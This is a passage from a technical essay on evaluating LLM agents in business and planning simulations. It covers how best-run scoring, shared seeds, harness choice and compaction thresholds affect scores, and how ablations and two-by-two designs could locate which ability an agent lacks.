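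The best run shows what an agent can achieve at least once. CEO-Bench ranks models this way, and the method rewards inconsistency. For any three numbers, the gap between the largest and the smallest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps. Two independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, so the expected range of three draws is

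$$\frac{1}{2} \times 3 \times \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

A normal distribution is symmetrical, so the largest draw lies half this range above the mean $\mu$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of three}] = \mu + \frac{3\sigma}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.85\sigma.$$

Suppose one agent averages \$2 million with a standard deviation of \$0.1 million, and another averages \$1 million with a standard deviation of \$2 million. Their best runs would average about \$2.1 million and \$2.7 million, so the agent with half the average profit would usually rank first.

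Many CEO-Bench runs end at zero, so the results aren't normally distributed. The effect can be even larger for an agent that either makes a fortune or goes bankrupt. If such an agent succeeds in one run out of three on average, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is $1 - (2/3)^3 \approx 70\%$. GPT-5.6 Sol's second place is what one would expect from an agent like this.

All 48 runs also used seed 42. Sharing a seed makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because no model gets an easier market than another. But the ranking could change in a market where competitors launch products at other times. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation between markets and $\sigma_r$ the one between runs in the same market, then an average over $m$ seeds with $k$ runs on each has the variance

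$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{mk}.$$

Repeating runs on one seed reduces only the second term. With a budget of three runs per model, running each model once on each of three seeds would give a better estimate of its average performance, and every model could still play the same three markets.

### What the harness changes

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort, using two harnesses at each level. Only the provider-specific harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

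| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, provider-specific | Cost, standard | Cost, provider-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | \$50,000 | \$23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | \$38,000 | \$21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | \$48,000 | \$19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$41,000 | \$19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | \$37,000 | \$18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,000 | \$17,000 |

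Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing the reasoning effort. Astra did much better with no extra reasoning and the provider-specific harness than with maximum reasoning and the standard one. The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best result with each harness, and those results come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort.

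Keeping the hidden reasoning also saved money at every level, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the provider-specific one. Oddly, "none" beat "low" by 18 points with the standard harness, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

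A provider's own software doesn't always help, though. Chen and colleagues ran most of their CEO-Bench tests with a minimal harness of their own, because two open-source ones didn't manage the agent's history reliably enough over 500 simulated days. When they tried Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, both models took far fewer turns per day and earned less than with the minimal harness. They suspect the cause is the standing instructions, which Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for software engineering. But Sol also went bankrupt in two of its three runs with the minimal harness, so the drop in earnings is weak evidence unless it holds over several runs.

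In EBR-bench, Epoch AI changed only one setting, the length at which the harness compacts the history. It compared a threshold of 250,000 tokens with one at about 90% of the model's context window, usually around 900,000 tokens.

| Model | Change in score with the lower threshold | In objectives, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
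| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

Switching both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 from the higher threshold to the lower one changes the difference between their scores by 25 points, or more than five objectives. That is as large as the biggest learning gain Epoch AI has reported on this benchmark. For a while, Epoch AI ran every model with both thresholds and published the better result. To save money, it now uses the lower threshold, 250,000 tokens, for every model except the Fable series, which keeps the higher one.

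### A common harness or each provider's own

When all models use the same harness, a difference in scores can't come from one company's better software. A shared harness also keeps out human expertise built for a particular test. The Decoder reports that with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 environment the harness had been set up for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Researchers can also inspect every part of a shared harness, whereas ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves between requests.

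Using the same harness for every model can still favor some models over others. Requiring all EBR-bench models to use 250,000 tokens would lower Fable 5's score by two and a half objectives. A common harness can also make a model look incapable of something it does for its customers every day. An outside audit recommended a single compaction method for all models. Epoch AI found the suggestion compelling but let models use their providers' own compaction, because it wanted to measure them as people are most likely to use them.

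The Opus 4.6 result is a good argument against harnesses built for one game, but not against general features such as compaction, which work the same way in a new game. Astra scored 99.9% on games that aren't public, so that score can't come from software tailored to them.

Which harness to use depends on the claim. To say that one model is better than another, a researcher needs to use the same harness for both or spend equal effort adapting a harness to each. To say that models can't do something, the researcher should first try the best general harness, because a failure with notes alone may only show that the notes were inadequate. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels. This costs more, but it lets readers see how much a model depends on its harness.

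### What a score report should state

- The exact model, its reasoning effort, the date and the version of the benchmark.
- The harness, including its tools, what it lets the agent remember and when it compacts the history.
- The number of runs, seeds and maps, with the result of every run, including bankruptcies and runs that stopped early.
- Whether the headline is an average or a best run, and whether a ± is a standard deviation or a standard error.
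- Where the reference point comes from, and how much practice, information and tuning it had compared with the agent.
- How many settings the researchers tried before choosing the one they report.
- The cost of a run.

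## Whether a combined test shows which ability is missing

Even a carefully reported score combines planning, learning and the handling of chance in a single number. GPT-5's 4.44% on medium MAPs could come from short-sighted investment, a poor grasp of the rules, badly placed rides or all of these. Designers of combined benchmarks accept this ambiguity because they believe separate tests would miss something.

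### The case for testing abilities together

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (MAPs) and Chen and colleagues (CEO-Bench) argue that separate tests can't establish that an agent is ready for real decisions. They reason that real decisions require planning, learning and a sense of the odds at the same time, and that an agent good at each of these alone may still fail when it needs them all.

Running a business takes all these abilities, although plenty of useful work doesn't, such as fixing a bug that a test has already located. But an agent could have each ability and still fail, as the drinks stand shows. Suppose again that 20, 40 or 60 customers come with equal probability, and that a bottle is worth buying if it has more than a one-in-four chance of selling. An owner who doesn't know the pattern starts with 40 bottles a day and keeps perfect records, which show sales of 20 on a third of days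 and 40 on the rest. Judging by those records, 40 is the right order. The owner never finds out that 60 people sometimes come, and earns an average of \$93.33 a day instead of the \$100 that ordering 60 would bring.

This owner can calculate odds and keep accounts, but doesn't notice that the size of the order limits what the records can show. A calculation test that supplied the true demand would miss this problem, and so would a record-keeping test in which the cooler never ran out.

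Tests of separate abilities could still predict how well an agent combines them, even if having each ability doesn't guarantee that it can. If all the abilities improve together from one model to the next, a few short tests might rank agents almost as accurately as a 500-day simulation. Checking this would require running the same models on a simulated business and on matched tests of its parts, which nobody seems to have done.

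### What a low score leaves open

The usual objection to combined tests is that a low score doesn't show which ability is missing. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, illustrate this with an agent that has to make four independent repairs to a program and succeeds at each 80% of the time. It should complete all four in $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of attempts, so a score of 41% is not a sign of a special weakness on long tasks. A score of 10% would be a sign of one, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had damaged the code with earlier repairs, lost track of the goal or failed to check its work.

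Peng and colleagues propose measuring the shortfall as

$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}},$$

where $P_{\text{expected}}$ comes from testing the same agent on each stage separately. In the example, $\Gamma = \ln(0.41/0.10) \approx 1.41$. A value near zero would mean that the whole task is about as hard as its parts predict.

They haven't run the full procedure, but they describe a coding benchmark, ChainSWE, that comes close. Agents fixed 58.9% of its bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The bugs were the same, so the agents' earlier work must have made the later repairs harder.

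This method doesn't transfer directly to a business simulation, because a month of trading isn't passed or failed, so there are no monthly pass probabilities to multiply. Researchers have to change the environment instead and see how the total changes. Such ablations are the main reply to the objection, but their strength depends on what else changes at the same time.

### Easy and medium parks

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compare the easy and medium levels of MAPs to measure long-horizon planning. GPT-5 falls from 8.80% of the human score on easy to 4.44% on medium. Of the other five language models, four also score lower on medium and GPT-5 Nano scores higher.

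However, medium doubles the game from 50 days to 100 and also adds research, so the longer horizon may not be the only cause of the drop. People also make good use of the extra days, which raises the human figure, so a model's percentage could fall even if its park were worth the same. The drop is also uncertain, because with nine games at each level, GPT-5's loss of 4.4 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

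The game records suggest that research caused at least some of the trouble. In 13 of the 14 games where models other than GPT-5 researched the blue roller coaster, they never built one because it was too expensive. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept their parks small while they saved up for a single step of research. Expert players usually research at least the blue grade of everything, including staff, but only one model researched staff at all, and only in one game.

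Paying to unlock a ride the agent can't afford can fairly be called bad long-term planning, but it is a different weakness from losing track of a plan after 60 days, and the two need different remedies. Running the game for 100 days with everything unlocked, and for 50 days with research, would help separate them. There seem to be no published results for either version.

### A shorter company and a weaker competitor

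Chen and colleagues cut the CEO-Bench simulation from 500 days to 50 without adding anything to it, and told the agents to maximise their cash over the shorter period. None of the models they tested finished with more than the starting \$1 million.

So length is probably not the only difficulty. But a shorter run also leaves less time to recover an investment. With monthly billing, no customer can pay more than twice in 50 days, so the heavy early spending that paid off for Claude Fable 5 in the full simulation would be a mistake in the short one.

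A good agent would have adjusted by spending much less, and one that spent almost nothing should have kept most of its \$1 million. An estimate of the most anyone could earn in 50 days is missing. If a profit is impossible, finishing below \$1 million does not by itself indicate failure, and only the size of the loss matters. Running the rule-based baseline for 50 days, perhaps with its spending retuned, would give a first estimate.

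Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, but no other model, against weaker competitors. The competitor usually raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the agent's improvements, but in these tests they set this to 10%, 20% or 30%. In further tests, the competitor ignored the agent and only followed a preset schedule, or there was no competitor. Sonnet generally did better against weaker competitors, and much better without one.

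They conclude that the changing environment is a crucial part of the difficulty. That may be right, but removing the competitor also makes customers' expectations rise less, so even an agent that never adapts can keep more customers. A better control would raise expectations by the same total amount in small steps announced in advance. If Sonnet then did well, its problem was probably a failure to notice or predict the changes. If it still lost money, the problem was probably something else, such as its prices or its spending.

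The same difficulty affects any ablation scored in money. Changing the environment alters both how hard it is to decide well and how much a good decision earns. Running a fixed reference strategy in both versions helps, because the gap between the agent's earnings and the strategy's can then be compared across versions instead of the agent's raw totals.

### Planning with nothing hidden

Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach in January 2026, using their questions about a graph of facts, which involve no learning or chance. They tested the greedy, beam-search and lookahead methods, along with their own method, FLARE. FLARE simulates possible futures three steps deep, has a language model compare them, uses the results to revise its estimate of the first step, and replans after every move.

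| Method | Accuracy on complex questions | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The accuracy figures are averages over four models and two agent designs on one set of questions, while the other columns combine several sets. A "trap" is a step that scores well immediately but leads to a bad outcome later. Beam search chose traps even more often than the greedy method, yet it was more accurate, presumably because it kept other paths open.

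Across three sets of questions and two agent designs, the small Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o with the greedy method in five of six comparisons, and trailed by 0.1 points in the other. Bad luck and hidden information can't explain these differences, so the method of choosing steps must. (FLARE also uses more computation per decision, but the other methods stopped improving when given more.)

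It's less clear that agents need an explicit search like this. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, FLARE succeeded on 77.8% of tasks and a basic agent loop on 61.3%. A model trained by trial and error reached 77.4%, and it reasoned before acting but ran no search. Training can apparently teach a model to avoid many short-sighted choices. All these models are old, so the gaps may be much smaller now.

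Testing planning in isolation also can't show how much it matters in a business. Looking ahead works in Wang and colleagues' graph because the agent can simulate each step correctly. In MAPs, looking ahead helped GPT-5 Nano when it used a perfect simulator and hurt it when it used a learned one. An agent that gained a lot from planning in the graph might gain nothing in a park it didn't understand.

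### An invented two-by-two experiment

A researcher needs at least four versions of a task to find out whether two difficulties make each other worse. The scores below are invented.

| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 60 |
| Long | 60 | 20 |

Making the short, deterministic task longer costs 20 points, and so does adding chance. If the losses simply added up, the long, stochastic version would score 40. It scores 20, so the combination costs 20 points more than the two separate losses:

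$$(80-20) - \big[(80-60) + (80-60)\big] = 20.$$

A plausible cause would be an early run of bad luck that hardly matters in a short game but bankrupts the agent in a long one.

The example also shows how ordinary ablations can mislead. Removing chance from the hardest version raises the score by 40 points, and shortening the task instead also raises it by 40. The two gains add up to 80 points, although the hardest version scores only 60 points below the easiest. Adding either difficulty alone to the easiest version lowers the score by 20 points, so the two losses leave 20 of the 60 points unexplained. CEO-Bench's ablations start from the full simulation, so if its difficulties make one another worse, the ablations will overstate what each contributes.

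Whether there is an extra loss can depend on whether the researcher adds or multiplies the separate effects. Length and chance each reduce the score of 80 by a quarter. The expected score for the combined test is $80 - 20 - 20 = 40$ if the losses add, and $80 \times 0.75 \times 0.75 = 45$ if the effects multiply. A real score of 43 would therefore show an extra loss only under the multiplication rule. The researcher should choose the rule before seeing the results.

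The extra loss is also noisy because it combines four noisy scores. If single games vary with a standard deviation of 15 points and each version is played $n$ times, the extra loss has a standard error of $2 \times 15/\sqrt{n}$. An extra loss of 20 points reaches twice its standard error at nine games per version, or 36 in all.

Even a perfect two-by-two experiment can only show which features of the task hurt the agent, not which ability it lacks. Chance could lower the score because the agent misjudges odds, because it learns more slowly from noisy results, or because it abandons a good plan after one bad day. To tell these causes apart, the researcher would also have to give the agent help, such as the true odds or a set of good notes.

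### Benchmarks with separate controls

The published test closest to the invented design is a planning puzzle in *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026). The agent fills gaps in a grid, such as a course timetable, so that every entry meets its own conditions and the whole grid meets some overall limits. *AgentCE-Bench* controls length through the number of gaps, from 1 to 21, and difficulty through decoys, which are entries that look fine by themselves but break an overall limit. Six lengths and nine decoy settings make 54 combinations in each of six subjects.

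Yang and colleagues tested 13 models, whose scores generally fell as either control increased. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, averaged 84.9%. They also made tool calls fail at random, 10% or 30% of the time, and found that scores on the longest and hardest puzzles suffered most. That resembles the extra loss in the invented table. But longer puzzles need more calls and so have more failures, which could produce the pattern even if each failure were equally harmful. The experiment used one model in one subject, with a single puzzle per combination. Since the agent can usually repeat a failed call, the experiment measures persistence more than judgment about risk.

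Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested LLM agents in a small grid game under several kinds of uncertainty, first all together and then one at a time. The player has to collect three keys and leave by a door, but sees only nearby tiles, some of them incorrectly. Hazards also spread, and the player is sometimes moved without warning. With every kind of uncertainty present, GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest.

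The separate tests gave some odd results. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment moved it every ten steps, and moderate noise seemed to help two of the models. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that disruption can help a model explore. But each win rate comes from only five games, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of 22 percentage points. They also didn't test difficulties in pairs, so their results can't show which difficulties make each other worse.

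*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) varies how much an agent has to keep track of and how strongly the parts depend on one another. In three controlled environments, a small increase in either took agents from reliable to failing. The paper argues that accumulated errors would have produced a more gradual decline, but they can also produce a steep one. Over 100 steps, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 95% per step cuts overall success from 37% to under 1%. Still, if such thresholds are common, a two-by-two table can mislead. If all four versions were on the safe side of the threshold, the table would show no extra loss from combining the two factors, but if only the hardest version crossed it, the table would show a huge one. Designers would need to test more than two levels of each factor.

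Other benchmarks vary one factor. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) increases the minimum number of actions a task needs and tracks how the mix of failures changes. *OdysseyArena* (2026) runs the same games with and without the rules in the prompt, a comparison missing for ARC-AGI-3. Leading models did well with the rules and much worse when they had to discover them, which suggests that learning is the weakness. But the benchmark fixes all its random events in advance, so it can't show whether chance makes discovery harder.

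*Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) compares deterministic and stochastic versions of a grid task, and agents did much worse in the stochastic one. But "stochastic" there means the reward is in a random place. The agent has to search for it, which is a problem of hidden information rather than unpredictable actions.

### From noticing a problem to fixing it

Researchers can also look for the missing ability within a combined test by tracing what the agent noticed, what it did next and whether that helped. He et al. attribute 47% of the bankruptcies in YC-Bench to dishonest clients that the agent failed to detect. Some of those companies might have gone bankrupt anyway, and only a rerun without the dishonest clients could show whether they would have.

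*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, which simulates a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days and can restart any run from any morning. Each business comes in three versions that look identical on the first day. In the first, conditions stay normal. In the second, customers order less in the weeks after a short delivery. In the third, customers react the same way, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from day 21. A fixed buying rule averaged \$6,412 in profit across the three versions, and only 3 of 16 models beat it. GPT-6 Astra did best with \$7,749.

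The models often identified what was wrong. Bansal and colleagues found 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote in its notes, after a week of frequent shortages, that it should stock more of a product. The model raised its order in only eight of them. When the researchers replayed these cases with the orders recommended in the notes, profit rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. In these cases, the agent had identified a remedy it could afford but failed to carry it out.

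The figures on lost customers are harder to interpret. Agents can protect customers by having missing goods bought locally, at about two and a half times the wholesale price. In 323 runs where short deliveries drove customers away, the agent wrote down the connection in 69 and protected every customer within three days in 12. But an agent that protects every customer from the start has little to notice, and this measure counts it as a failure. Gemini 4 Argon was protecting every customer by day 14.

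A training experiment gives better evidence that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate abilities. Bansal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue other models' runs from saved mornings. On a new business, the trained model recognised the effects of shortages about as often as it had before training (85.6%, compared with 84.7%). But it withdrew protection from customers once per run on average, down from 5.8 times.

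Profit rose by \$1,489, with a standard error of \$1,133, so the improvement in behaviour may have added little or no profit. The trained model kept its promises to customers but held too little stock to do so cheaply. It spent \$11,868 per run on emergency purchases, compared with \$4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending occurred while affordable wholesale offers were available.
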